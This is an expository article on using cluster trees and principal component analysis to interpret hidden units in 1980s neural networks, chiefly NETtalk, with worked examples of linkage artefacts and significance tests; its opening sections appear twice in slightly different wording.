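# Cluster and principal-component analysis of hidden-unit activations in 1980s and 1990s neural networks

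## Hidden states, cluster trees and principal components

Cluster analysis sorts the rows of a table of numbers into groups, and principal component analysis finds the directions in which the rows vary most. In the late 1980s researchers began to apply both methods to artificial neural networks. They trained a network on a task, recorded the activity of its internal units, and turned the recordings into a tree or a plot. The best-known results are the split between vowels and consonants inside NETtalk, a network that learned to turn English spelling into speech sounds, and the tree of word categories that the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman drew from a network trained to predict the next word. Judging how much these pictures reveal about what a network has learned requires knowing what the two methods do to any table of numbers, including a random one.

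### Layered networks and their hidden units

A layered network consists of units arranged in rows. The experimenter sets the activities of the first row, the input units, to encode an item such as a letter or a word. Each unit in the next row multiplies every incoming activity by the weight of its connection, adds the products and a constant called its bias, and passes the total x through an S-shaped function such as 1/(1 + e^(−x)) to get its own activity, a number between 0 and 1. Each later row does the same with the activities of the row before it, and the activities of the last row, the output units, are the network's answer.

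Hidden units are the units between input and output. The task specifies the right activity for each output unit but not for the hidden units, whose activity depends on the learned weights.

*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described the learning procedure called back-propagation. The procedure compares the network's output with the correct answer, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would change the error. It shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this over many passes through the training examples.

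In a small network, a researcher can often see what the hidden units do by looking at the weights. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network with six input units, two hidden units and one output unit to detect whether a row of six zeros and ones was symmetrical about its middle. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns, each hidden unit had weights of equal size and opposite sign for inputs at mirror-image positions, so the weighted inputs from a symmetrical pattern summed to zero. A negative bias kept both hidden units off, and the output unit, which had a positive bias, came on. The weights on each side of the middle were in the ratio 1:2:4, which gave each of the eight possible half-patterns a different sum, so only symmetrical patterns cancelled. Any other pattern switched on one of the hidden units, which switched off the output unit.

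Their second network could still be read this way, with a little more effort. It learned facts about 24 people in two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", it had to name the relative. Six hidden units received the input that identified the person. Judging by their weights, one mainly separated English from Italian people, another encoded the person's generation, and another encoded the branch of the family.

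Interpreting hidden units one at a time largely failed for NETtalk, which had 80 hidden units and 18,629 weights. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) found that about a fifth of the hidden units were highly active for any given input. A few had a clear role, such as one that responded only to vowels, but most took part in several regularities at once. When Sejnowski and Rosenberg retrained the network from different random weights, it performed about as well, but they could not find units with the same function in both networks.

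Part of this trouble arises because the order of hidden units is arbitrary. If a researcher swaps two hidden units along with all their connections, the network behaves exactly as before. A network with eighty hidden units can therefore be arranged in 80! equivalent ways, a number with 119 digits, and there is no reason to expect "unit 17" in one network to match "unit 17" in another. A useful description must stay the same when the units are reordered, and distances between whole patterns of activity meet this requirement.

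### The hidden state as a point in space

Suppose a network has two hidden units and a certain word gives them the activities 0.9 and 0.1. These two numbers are the hidden state for that word, and they give the position of a point on graph paper. A second word at (0.8, 0.2) lies close to the first, at a distance of 0.14, and a third at (0.1, 0.9) lies far from it, at a distance of 1.13. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two words' activities on each unit. With 80 hidden units, the hidden state is a point in a space of 80 dimensions, which nobody can draw, but the same formula applies. Other measures, such as one minus the correlation between two hidden states, can rank the pairs differently.

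A researcher also has to choose whether to analyse every token, meaning each occurrence of a word or sound in its context, or to average over the occurrences. Averaging leaves one point for each word, phoneme or letter-to-sound correspondence (a letter paired with the phoneme it stands for, such as c with /k/). These type averages give a readable tree of a few dozen leaves but hide the spread around each average. Two words whose tokens overlap almost completely can still have slightly different averages, and the tree will show them as separate leaves with no sign of the overlap.

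### Growing a cluster tree

Agglomerative hierarchical clustering, the kind behind nearly all the trees discussed here, works from the bottom up:

1. Treat every point as a group of its own.
2. Measure the distance between every pair of groups.
3. Merge the two closest groups and record the distance at which they merged.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop when one group is left.

Joining n points into one tree always takes n − 1 merges. The dendrogram, or cluster tree, shows each merge as a fork whose height is the distance of the merge. The left-to-right order of the leaves has no meaning, because swapping the two branches of any fork leaves the record of merges unchanged. A tree with five leaves has 16 equally correct drawings, and two leaves drawn side by side may belong to different main branches.

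Step 2 needs a rule, called the linkage, for measuring the distance between groups with more than one member. Single linkage uses the distance between the two groups' nearest members. Complete linkage uses the distance between their furthest members, so each merge forms the most compact new group available. Average linkage uses the mean distance over all pairs with one member in each group.

Five points on a line, at 0, 1, 2.1, 3.3 and 4.6, show how much the linkage matters. The steps between neighbours are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, so the points thin out gradually, with no real gap.

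All three linkages begin by joining 0 and 1 at distance 1.0. Single linkage next adds 2.1 to the group {0, 1}, because 2.1 is 1.1 from the group's nearest member. The point 3.3 then joins at 1.2 and 4.6 at 1.3, so the tree is a chain that adds one point at a time.

Complete linkage uses the distance to a cluster's farthest member, so the point 2.1 is 2.1 away from {0, 1} but only 1.2 away from 3.3. The points 2.1 and 3.3 therefore merge at 1.2. The point 4.6 joins them at 2.5, its distance from 2.1, and the last merge comes at 4.6, the distance between the two ends of the data.

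| Merge | Single linkage | Complete linkage | Average linkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Second | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Third | 1.2 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Fourth | 1.3 | 4.6 | 2.83 |
| Main branches | {0, 1, 2.1, 3.3} and {4.6} | {0, 1} and {2.1, 3.3, 4.6} | {0, 1} and {2.1, 3.3, 4.6} |

The complete-linkage tree splits the data into two groups at the gap between 1 and 2.1, the second smallest in the data, while the two largest gaps lie inside one group. The long stems above the groups are not evidence that the groups are distinct. Under complete linkage, the final merge always occurs at the distance between the two points furthest apart in the whole set, regardless of what lies between them, so the tree tends to have long stems at the top.

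The same thing happens with larger data sets. Moisl (2015), in *Cluster Analysis for Corpus Linguistics*, clustered a perfectly regular grid of points. Single linkage gave a flat tree, which is right for a grid, but average linkage, complete linkage and Ward's method (which merges the groups whose merger least increases the scatter within groups) gave trees with elaborate structure. He also applied Ward's method to 100 random points and got two well-separated clusters, each with its own substructure.

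Single linkage can also mislead, because a few stray points between two real groups can form a bridge that causes it to chain the groups together. Moisl argues that it is in principle the most authoritative of the common linkages because it can find groups of any shape, but he makes an exception for noisy data. Hidden states averaged over irregular English spellings or over sentences are probably noisy.

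One way to choose between trees is by their cophenetic correlation, which measures how well each tree preserves the original distances. It is the correlation, across all pairs of points, between the distance separating two points and the height at which they first fall into the same group. On a sample of 12 speakers from a dialect corpus, Moisl obtained 0.81 for average linkage, 0.78 for single linkage and 0.61 for complete linkage, although the complete-linkage tree was the most appealing to look at. For the five points above, all three trees score about 0.6, so the correlation can't be used to choose between them, even though they disagree about whether there are two groups.

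In practice, experts have often chosen the linkage, and the height at which to cut the tree into groups, by picking the version that makes most sense to them. The risk is that a phonetician who knows that vowels differ from consonants will find a tree with that division convincing and may not look hard at the alternatives.

### Testing for real clusters

The clustering algorithm returns a tree for any data, so the tree alone isn't evidence that the data contain clusters. Statisticians test for clusters by comparing the data with what they would expect if there were none, and the tests differ mainly in what counts as "no clusters".

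The Hopkins statistic compares the data with randomly scattered points. A researcher picks some data points at random and adds up the distance from each to its nearest neighbour, then scatters the same number of artificial points at random through the space and adds up the distance from each to the nearest data point. The statistic is the second sum divided by the total of both. If the data are scattered at random, the two sums are about equal and the value is near 0.5. If the data form tight clumps, the first sum shrinks and the value approaches 1. Moisl reports 0.95 for a data set with obvious clusters and 0.56 for the random points that Ward's method had split into two neat branches. A high value shows that the data are not random, but it doesn't show which branches of the tree are reliable.

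Hartigans' dip test uses a different baseline. *The bixplot* (2025), which proposes a way to draw data with two peaks, applies the test to decide whether one-dimensional data have more than one peak.

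## Hidden states, cluster trees and principal components

Cluster analysis and principal component analysis are statistical methods for summarising large tables of numbers. Cluster analysis sorts the rows into groups, and principal component analysis finds the directions in which the rows vary most. In the late 1980s researchers began to apply both to artificial neural networks by training a network on a task, recording the activity of its internal units, and turning the recordings into a tree or a plot. The best-known results are the split between vowels and consonants inside NETtalk, a network that learned to turn English spelling into speech sounds, and the tree of word categories that the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman drew from a network trained to predict the next word. To judge how far such pictures show what a network has learned, readers need to know what the two methods do to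 any table of numbers, including a random one.

### Layered networks and their hidden units

A layered network consists of simple units arranged in rows. The experimenter sets the activities of the first row, the input units, to encode an item such as a letter or a word. Each unit in the next row multiplies every incoming activity by the weight of its connection, sums the products, and adds a constant called its bias. It then passes the total x through an S-shaped function such as 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which gives an activity between 0 and 1. Each later row does the same with the activities of the row before it, and the pattern of activity in the last row, the output units, is the network's answer.

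Hidden units are the units between input and output. The task specifies the correct activity for the output units but not for the hidden units, whose activity depends on the learned weights.

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) described the back-propagation learning procedure in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. The procedure compares the network's output with the correct answer and works backwards through the rows of units to calculate how a small change in each weight would change the error. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this over many passes through the training examples.

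In a small network, a researcher can often see what the hidden units do by looking at the weights. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network with six input units, two hidden units and one output unit to detect whether a row of six zeros and ones was symmetrical about its middle. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns, the solution was visible in the weights. For each hidden unit, inputs at mirror-image positions had weights of equal size and opposite sign, so symmetrical patterns summed to zero. The weights on each side of the middle were in the ratio 1:2:4, which gave each of the eight possible half-patterns a different sum, so only symmetrical patterns cancelled. When they did, a negative bias kept both hidden units off, and the output unit came on because of its positive bias. Any other pattern switched on one of the hidden units, which switched off the output.

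Their second network could still be read this way, with a little more effort. It learned facts about 24 people in two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", it had to name the relative. Six hidden units received the input that identified the person. Judging by the weights, one mainly separated English from Italian people, another encoded the person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family.

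Interpreting hidden units one at a time failed for NETtalk, which had 80 hidden units and 18,629 weights. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) found that about a fifth of the hidden units were highly active for any given input. A few units had a clear role, such as one that responded only to vowels, but most were involved in several regularities at once. Networks trained from different random weights performed about equally well, but Sejnowski and Rosenberg could not find units in different networks that had the same function.

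Part of this trouble is that the order of hidden units is arbitrary. If a researcher swaps two hidden units along with all their connections, the network behaves exactly as before. A network with 80 hidden units therefore has 80! equivalent arrangements, a number with 119 digits, and there is no reason to expect "unit 17" in one network to match "unit 17" in another. A useful description must stay the same when the units are reordered, as distances between whole patterns of activity do.

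### The hidden state as a point in space

Suppose a network has two hidden units, and a certain word gives them activities of 0.9 and 0.1. These two numbers are the hidden state for that word, and they can be plotted as a point on a graph. A second word at (0.8, 0.2) lies 0.14 from the first, and a third at (0.1, 0.9) lies 1.13 from the first. Each distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two words' activities on each unit. The same formula works with 80 hidden units, where the hidden state is a point in an 80-dimensional space that cannot be drawn. Other measures, such as one minus the correlation between two hidden states, can rank the pairs differently.

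A researcher also has to choose which points to analyse. One option is to use every token, meaning each occurrence of a word or sound in its context. The other is to average over the occurrences and keep one point for each word, phoneme or letter-to-sound correspondence (a letter paired with the phoneme it stands for in a given word, such as c with /k/). These type averages give a readable tree of a few dozen leaves, but they hide the spread around each average. Two words whose tokens overlap almost completely can still have slightly different averages, and the tree will show them as separate leaves with no sign of the overlap.

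### Growing a cluster tree

Agglomerative hierarchical clustering, the kind that produced the NETtalk tree, works from the bottom up:

1. Treat every point as a group of its own.
2. Measure the distance between every pair of groups.
3. Merge the two closest groups and record the distance at which they merged.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop when one group is left.

Clustering n points always takes n − 1 merges. The dendrogram, or cluster tree, draws each merge as a fork whose height is the distance at which the merge happened. The left-to-right order of the leaves is arbitrary, because swapping the two branches of any fork doesn't change the record of merges. A tree with five leaves therefore has 16 equally correct drawings, and two adjacent leaves may belong to different main branches.

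Step 2 needs a rule, called the linkage, for measuring the distance between groups with more than one member. Single linkage uses the distance between their two nearest members. Complete linkage uses the distance between their two furthest members, which favours compact groups. Average linkage uses the mean distance over all pairs with one member in each group.

Five points on a line, at 0, 1, 2.1, 3.3 and 4.6, are enough to show how much the linkage matters. The distances between neighbours are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, so the spacing grows gradually, with no real gap.

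All three linkages first join 0 and 1 at distance 1.0. Under single linkage, a point's distance from a group is its distance from the group's nearest member, so 2.1 joins {0, 1} at 1.1, then 3.3 joins at 1.2 and 4.6 at 1.3. The tree is a chain that grows one point at a time.

Complete linkage measures the distance between two clusters by their farthest members. The point 2.1 is therefore 2.1 away from {0, 1} but only 1.2 away from 3.3, so 2.1 and 3.3 merge at 1.2. The point 4.6 joins them at 2.5, its distance from 2.1. The last merge comes at 4.6, the distance between the points 0 and 4.6.

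| Merge | Single linkage | Complete linkage | Average linkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Second | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Third | 1.2 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Fourth | 1.3 | 4.6 | 2.83 |
| Main branches | {0, 1, 2.1, 3.3} and {4.6} | {0, 1} and {2.1, 3.3, 4.6} | {0, 1} and {2.1, 3.3, 4.6} |

The complete-linkage tree splits the data into two groups at the gap between 1 and 2.1, although this is the second-smallest gap and the two largest lie inside one group. The long branches leading to the two groups are not evidence that they are distinct either, because complete linkage always makes the final merge at the distance between the two points furthest apart in the whole set, whatever lies between them. Trees of this kind therefore tend to have long branches at the top.

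The same thing happens with larger data sets. In *Cluster Analysis for Corpus Linguistics*, Moisl (2015) clustered a regular grid of points. The single-linkage tree showed no groups, but average linkage, complete linkage and Ward's method (which merges the two groups whose union adds least to the scatter within groups) all gave richly structured trees. He also applied Ward's method to 100 random points and got two well-separated clusters, each with its own substructure.

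Single linkage can be misleading, because a few stray points between two real groups can cause it to merge the groups. Moisl argues that it is in principle the most authoritative of the common linkages because it can find groups of any shape, but he makes an exception for noisy data. Hidden states from a network trained on irregular English spellings are probably noisy.

One way to choose between trees is to compare their cophenetic correlations, which measure how well each tree preserves the original distances. This is the correlation, across all pairs of points, between the distance separating two points and the height at which they first join the same group. On a sample of 12 speakers from a dialect corpus, Moisl obtained 0.81 for average linkage, 0.78 for single linkage and 0.61 for complete linkage, although the complete-linkage tree was the most appealing to look at. For the five points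 above, all three trees score about 0.6, so the measure doesn't help choose between them, even though the trees differ on whether there are two groups.

In practice, experts have often chosen the linkage, and the height at which to cut the tree into groups, by picking the version that makes the most sense. The risk is that a phonetician who knows that vowels differ from consonants will find a tree with that division convincing and may not look hard at the alternatives.

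### Testing for real clusters

The clustering algorithm returns a tree for any data, so the tree alone is not evidence that the data contain clusters. Statisticians compare the data with what they would expect if there were no clusters, and their tests differ mainly in how they define "no clusters".

The Hopkins statistic compares the data with points scattered at random. A researcher picks some data points and adds up the distance from each to its nearest neighbour in the data, then scatters the same number of artificial points through the space and adds up their distances to the nearest data point. The statistic is the second sum divided by the total of both. For random data the two sums are about equal, so the value is near 0.5. If the data form tight clumps, the first sum shrinks and the value approaches 1. Moisl reports 0.95 for a data set with obvious clusters and 0.56 for his random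 points, which Ward's method had grouped into two tidy branches. A high value rules out randomness but doesn't show which branches of the tree are real clusters.

Hartigans' dip test, from 1985, treats clusters as separate peaks in the density of the data. *The bixplot* (2025), a proposal for plotting data with two peaks, defines the test for points on a line. The test compares the cumulative curve of the data with the closest curve that a single-peaked distribution could have, and measures the largest vertical gap between the two. Hidden states have many dimensions, so the test does not apply to them directly. The dist-dip test instead applies the dip test to the distances between all pairs of points. Separate clusters produce two peaks, because many distances within groups are short and many between groups are long. *Melodic contour does not cluster* (2026) applies the dist-dip test to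 the shapes of melodies, which scholars had sorted into types, and concludes that the types do not correspond to clusters.

Neither test evaluates a particular fork. Kimes, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering*, test the forks one at a time, from the top of the tree down. In their illustration, one fork joined groups of 43 and 53 points. They fitted a single bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to those 96 points, drew 1,000 artificial sets of 96 from it, and clustered each set in the same way. Only 2% of the artificial sets had a final merge as high as the one in the real data. Because some of a tree's many forks would pass by chance, they apply a stricter threshold to smaller branches, and a fork can count as significant only if the fork above it does.

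They also used a second measure of clustering, the share of the total scatter (the summed squared distances from the mean) that remains inside the two groups. For the five points on a line, the complete-linkage groups leave 27% inside. Data without clusters can give similar figures. Cutting any long row of evenly spaced points in the middle leaves 25%, and cutting a one-dimensional bell curve at its mean leaves 36%. The share therefore has to be compared with a suitable baseline. Against a bell curve, a long, evenly spaced row would look clustered. Hidden units are open to the same error because the S-shaped function squeezes large totals towards 0 or 1, so activities can be far from bell-shaped without falling into categories. In their simulations, Kimes and colleagues also set a minimum of ten points for a branch, which would leave most of the small groups in a tree of a few dozen phonemes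 or words untested.

An ordinary significance test is unreliable for comparing the averages of two clusters taken from the tree, because grouping nearby points makes the averages differ even when the data contain no real clusters. In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) drew 100 points from a single two-dimensional bell curve and used average linkage to divide them into three clusters. Over 2,000 such data sets, the ordinary test reported significant differences far too often. Clustering one half of the data and testing on the other half did not solve the problem, because the researcher still has to assign the held-out points to clusters by their position. Gao, Bien and Witten instead compare the observed difference only with data sets in which the algorithm would have found the same two clusters. *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) extends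 this kind of test to any linkage by adding randomness to the merging.

*Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) warns that a valid contrast between two selected clusters is not automatically a finding about the underlying components that produced the data. Neural networks present a further problem, because two groups of hidden states may be truly separate and still make no difference to the output.

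### Principal components, and variance that the network ignores

That last possibility is easiest to see with principal component analysis, which finds directions in the data instead of groups. Rosenberg's *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations* (1987) defines the first principal component as the weighted combination of variables that accounts for the most variance in the data. The second accounts for the most remaining variance, and so on. Rosenberg says the components are typically hard to interpret.

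The calculation starts with the mean activity of each hidden unit over all the recorded hidden states. Subtracting this mean from the unit's activity in each state gives its deviation in that state. The covariance of two units is the product of their deviations, averaged over all states. It is positive if the two units tend to rise and fall together, and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. A unit's covariance with itself is its variance. The covariance matrix C holds all these numbers, with one row and one column per unit.

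For any unit vector v, the variance of the hidden states along v is vᵀCv. If v is an eigenvector of C, the matrix scales it without turning it, so that Cv = λv, and the variance along v equals the eigenvalue λ. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the first principal component. The others follow in decreasing order of eigenvalue, each perpendicular to the rest, and the eigenvalues add up to the total variance.

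If two hidden units each have variance 2 and their covariance is 1, their covariance matrix has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Multiplying it by (1, 1) gives (3, 3), so the direction in which both units rise together is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1), so the direction in which one unit rises while the other falls is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. The total variance is 4. The first principal component accounts for 75% of it, so a researcher who could plot only one axis would choose that component.

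If an output unit is connected to these two hidden units with weights 1 and −1, its total input is the first activity minus the second. Moving a hidden state along the first component changes both activities by the same amount, so the difference stays the same. The output depends only on the second component, which carries 25% of the variance. A plot of the first component would therefore miss all the variation that affects the output, even though it would show 75% of the variance in the hidden layer.

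Cluster trees have the same weakness, because distance also counts every direction equally. Hidden states that deviate from the mean by (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are 2.83 apart and could easily end up in different main branches, though this output unit responds to them identically. States at (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) are only 1.41 apart, but the unit's total input differs by 2 between them. Neither the tree nor the plot shows which differences affect the output. Finding that out requires using the output weights, or changing the hidden state along a chosen direction and watching the output.

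### Four possible sources of structure

Any structure researchers find in hidden states can come from learning, the training data, the architecture or the method of analysis. More than one of these may contribute to the same cluster tree.

Pictures of hidden-unit activations are interesting when they show structure that the network learned. The family-tree network used a local code for its input and output, with a separate unit for each person, so the encoding made no two people more alike than any other two. The hidden units nevertheless came to represent generation and family branch, which the encoding cannot have supplied, and the network answered correctly on the four facts that Rumelhart and colleagues had left out of its training.

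Simple counts from the training data may reveal the same structure as a network's hidden states. After Rosenberg found that NETtalk's hidden states grouped vowels by where in the mouth a speaker forms them, he went back to the spellings and found much of the same grouping in the direct correspondences between vowel sounds and letters. The network had still learned those correspondences in its weights, but a tree of this kind may reveal more about English spelling than about neural networks. The natural check is to cluster the counts themselves and compare the trees.

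A network's hidden states can form clusters before any training. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams point out in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* that networks without hidden units map similar inputs to similar outputs. A hidden layer with random weights does much the same. If the weights are independent with mean zero and variance s², the squared distance between the total inputs that two patterns send to H hidden units is, on average, H × s² times the squared distance between the patterns. For three-letter words encoded with a separate unit for each letter in each position, the squared distance is 2 between "cat" and "cot" and 6 between "cat" and "dip". The hidden layer's total inputs keep this threefold difference on average, and the S-shaped activation function preserves most of it when the totals are small, because the function is nearly straight there. A cluster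 tree from such a network would put "cat" beside "cot" although the network had learned nothing, so an untrained copy of the same network makes a useful control.

The remaining source is the method of analysis. The five points on the line are the clearest example, because complete linkage split them into two groups even though the row has no gap. Trying a second linkage can expose this artefact, but not every linkage will. Average linkage produced the same two groups, and a researcher who had tried only these two methods would have taken the agreement for confirmation.

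## NETtalk's letter-to-sound clusters

Sejnowski and Rosenberg drew the NETtalk tree with complete linkage, the rule that split a row of five points in two although the row had no gap. Their tree also has two main branches, but one holds all the vowels and the other all the consonants. Complete linkage uses only the distances between hidden states, not vowel or consonant labels, so those distances must already separate the two groups. It is harder to establish what caused the separation, and much depends on how they coded the letters and sounds.

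### Architecture and training

NETtalk takes in seven letters at a time and produces the phoneme for the middle one. The three letters on each side provide context, which English pronunciation often depends on, as with the different a sounds in "gave" and "have". Each of the seven positions has 29 input units, 26 for the letters of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries, and exactly one of the 29 is on at a time. The 203 input units feed 80 hidden units, which feed 26 output units. The 18,629 adjustable weights consist of 18,320 connections and a threshold for each of the 309 units.

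Of NETtalk's 26 output units, 21 stand for features such as where in the mouth a speaker forms the sound, whether the vocal cords vibrate (voicing), and how high the tongue sits for a vowel. The other five mark stress and syllable boundaries. Each phoneme has a code, which is a particular combination of active units, and Sejnowski and Rosenberg took the network's answer to be the phoneme whose code made the smallest angle with the output. Silent letters get a continuation symbol, so "phone" becomes /f-on-/, with one symbol per letter.

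The weights started at random values between −0.3 and 0.3. Back-propagation adjusted them after every word, ignoring any output unit already within 0.1 of its target. Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained the network whose hidden units they analysed on the 1,000 most common words from a 20,012-word pocket dictionary. Common words are among the most irregular in English, yet the network got 95% of the phonemes right. A network with no hidden units levelled off at 82%.

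Sejnowski and Rosenberg argued that the hidden units must have found regularities in English, because the network was too small to memorise the dictionary. They estimated the precision of each weight at about 4 bits, based on how much random damage the weights could tolerate. This gave the whole network a capacity of roughly 80,000 bits, while the dictionary contained nearly 2,000,000. But the network they analysed had been trained on only 1,000 words, which take up about 100,000 bits at the dictionary's average of 100 bits per word, not much more than the network could hold. Performance on new words is better evidence, and a larger network with 120 hidden units got 77% of the phonemes right across the full dictionary after training on the same 1,000 words.

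### From activity patterns to 79 averages

Sejnowski and Rosenberg first examined the hidden units directly, drawing each unit's activity as a white square, larger for higher activity. They compared the patterns for different words in which the middle letter stood for the same phoneme, the /E/ of "bet". About 16 of the 80 units, or a fifth, were highly active for a typical input. That was too many for a local code and too few for a "holographic" one, in which every unit would take part in every pattern. Many units were highly active only for certain letters, sounds or letter-sound pairings.

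They suspected that these letter-to-sound correspondences were the main thing organising the hidden layer. To test this, they calculated a type average for each correspondence in the training words, which gave 79 lists of 80 numbers, and built the tree from the Euclidean distances between the lists.

Below the main split between vowels and consonants, the next most important variable for the vowels was the letter, so different sounds of the same letter tended to cluster together. The 1987 paper describes the consonants as following a mixed strategy, based more on similarity of sound. Sejnowski and Rosenberg's chapter in *Perspectives in Memory Research* (1988) describes them simply as grouped by sound. The distance scale on the tree runs to 3.5, which is how far apart two hidden states would be if about 12 of the 80 units were fully on in one and fully off in the other (3.5² is 12.25).

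The tree is informative, but it can't be used to test the hypothesis that led to it. Sejnowski and Rosenberg averaged the activations for each correspondence before clustering, so every leaf would have been a correspondence however the hidden layer was organised. A proper test would compare the spread of tokens within each correspondence with the distances between correspondences, but averaging had removed that spread.

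Averaging hides how the network treats a letter in individual contexts. The letter c, for example, usually stands for /s/ before e, i or y, as in "city", and for /k/ elsewhere, as in "cat". The tree has one leaf for each letter-to-sound pairing, so it can't show whether the network treats c before e like c before i, or whether the hard and soft cases overlap. That would take a separate tree of the individual contexts in which c occurs. The paper does report learning curves for hard and soft c. The network took longer to learn soft c than hard c, which occurs about twice as often in the training words, but eventually got soft c right every time. Children also have difficulty with soft c when they learn to read.

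There is good evidence that the network's output depends on the main split, between vowels and consonants. Sejnowski and Rosenberg also trained NETtalk on 1,024 words of transcribed speech from a first-grade child. Early in training, it gave the same vowel for every vowel and the same consonant for every consonant, which sounded like babbling through a speech synthesiser. After training, few of its errors confused a vowel with a consonant. However, the errors don't show which directions in the hidden layer carry the distinction.

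The distinction between vowels and consonants is also one of the easiest in the task. Apart from silent letters and a few letters such as y, the middle letter alone is nearly enough to tell them apart. Hidden units are most useful in harder cases that require context, and the top of the tree shows little about how they handle those cases.

### Three networks, nearly the same tree

Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks trained from different random weights. The final weights were completely different, but the trees had the same hierarchies, with some differences in the details.

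They could match patterns of activity across networks but not individual units, so they argued that networks are alike at the level of groups of units, and that researchers should not expect to find a network's constant properties in single units or connections. They extended the argument to the brain, suggesting that detailed wiring diagrams of the cerebral cortex might reveal little about its function, and that the right level of description might be assemblies of neurons, larger than a single cell but smaller than the whole population.

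The finding supports only part of this. It shows that the pattern of distances between correspondences survives a change of starting weights, which is not trivial because the networks' units have no fixed order. But every distance in the tree uses all 80 hidden units, so the tree groups correspondences without identifying a subset of units in one network that has the same function as a subset in another. An assembly of intermediate size may exist, but this analysis would look the same if the vowel–consonant difference were spread thinly over the entire layer.

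Sejnowski and Rosenberg also do not report a measure of how similar the trees were. The phrase "the same hierarchies, with some differences in the details" could cover anything from a few swapped leaves to substantial rearrangement below the first few forks. Correlating the 3,081 pairwise distances in one network with those in another would have measured the agreement directly, without clustering.

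The larger difficulty is that the three networks differed only in their starting weights. They had the same training words, the same seven-letter window and the same codes for letters and phonemes. The comparison therefore rules out an accident of the starting weights as the source of the tree, but anything the networks shared could still have produced it.

### Distances in the output code

The output code is the most worrying shared ingredient, because Sejnowski and Rosenberg had already used it to describe the phonemes to the network by their articulation. The appendix to their paper lists the code for each phoneme. One unit stands for both sounds made with the lips ("Labial") and vowels in the foremost position ("Front1"), and no unit stands for "unvoiced", which is coded as the absence of voicing.

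| Phoneme | Example | Articulatory units switched on |
|---|---|---|
| /p/ | pet | Labial/Front1, Stop |
| /b/ | bet | Labial/Front1, Stop, Voiced |
| /I/ | bit | Labial/Front1, High |
| /i/ | Pete | Labial/Front1, High, Tensed |
| /a/ | father | Palatal/Central2, Low, Tensed |

Since each unit's target is 0 or 1, the squared distance between two phonemes' target codes is the number of units on which they differ. The distance is 1 for /p/ and /b/, which differ only in voicing, and for /i/ and /I/, which differ only on the "tensed" unit. It is 4 for /b/ and /i/, which differ on the stop, voiced, high and tensed units. Clustering the target codes of these four phonemes, without any network, would put the two consonants on one branch and the two vowels on the other.

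The fifth phoneme, /a/, does not fit this pattern. Its squared distance from /I/ is 5, although both are vowels, while the squared distance between /p/ and /I/ is only 2. Complete linkage on the articulatory codes first joins /p/ to /b/ and /i/ to /I/, then merges those two pairs at a squared distance of 4, and adds /a/ last, at 6. So the 21 articulatory units alone do not separate vowels from consonants.

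The five remaining output units do much more to separate them. Each sounded vowel gets a number for its stress, which switches on the "strong" unit, the "weak" unit, or both. Every other letter gets an arrow pointing towards the stressed syllable, which switches on "left" or "right". The code for "atmosphere" is 1<>0>>>2<<, where the last arrow stands for the silent e.

A vowel and a consonant therefore always differ on at least two of these units. If the three vowels in the table have primary stress and the two consonants have the same arrow, the distance between each vowel and each consonant grows by 3, while the distances within each group don't change. Now /a/ joins the other vowels at 5, and the vowels merge with the consonants last, at 9. Clustering the correct answers alone produces the same main split as clustering the hidden-unit activations. Averaging over words with different stress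 patterns reduces the extra separation but can't remove it, because vowels never have arrows and sounded consonants never have stress.

The output code constrains the hidden states. Because training ignored errors below 0.1, a well-trained output unit should be above about 0.9 when its target is 1 and below about 0.1 when its target is 0. Those activities correspond to total inputs of about 2.2 and −2.2 on the S-shaped curve. Two groups of hidden states with opposite targets for a unit must therefore differ by at least about 4.4 in the total input they send to it.

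The 1988 chapter gives a standard deviation of 1.2 for the weights of a network trained on the child's speech. If the 80 weights into an output unit have about that spread, their vector has a length of roughly √80 × 1.2, or 10.7. For the unit's net input to differ by 4.4, the hidden states must then be at least 4.4/10.7, or about 0.4, apart. Each additional output unit on which the targets differ raises this minimum, unless its weight vector points in a similar direction.

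The output code forces some separation between vowels and consonants, but far less than the 3.5 at the top of the tree's scale. The rest could come from how back-propagation finds solutions, from spelling patterns, or from something else the network learned. The three-network comparison cannot distinguish these possibilities because all three had the same targets. Rosenberg later retrained NETtalk with a separate output unit for each phoneme, which is a much more direct test.

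The articulatory output code poorly explains why vowels group by letter. The a in "bake" is medium, tensed and in the second front position, and the a in "bat" is low and in the same position, so their codes differ on three units. The e in "bet" is medium and occupies both front positions, so its code differs from that of the a in "bake" on only two units. Clustering by the output code would therefore tend to join the a in "bake" to the e in "bet" before the a in "bat", whereas clustering by letter joins the two a's.

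Here the input code is the more likely source of the grouping by letter. Two correspondences with the same letter turn on the same input unit in the middle of the window, while two with different letters are a squared distance of 2 apart there. This could easily be the largest difference between the average inputs for common correspondences, because their neighbouring letters average out over many words. A hidden layer with random weights roughly preserves such distances, so even an untrained copy of NETtalk might group the vowels by letter.

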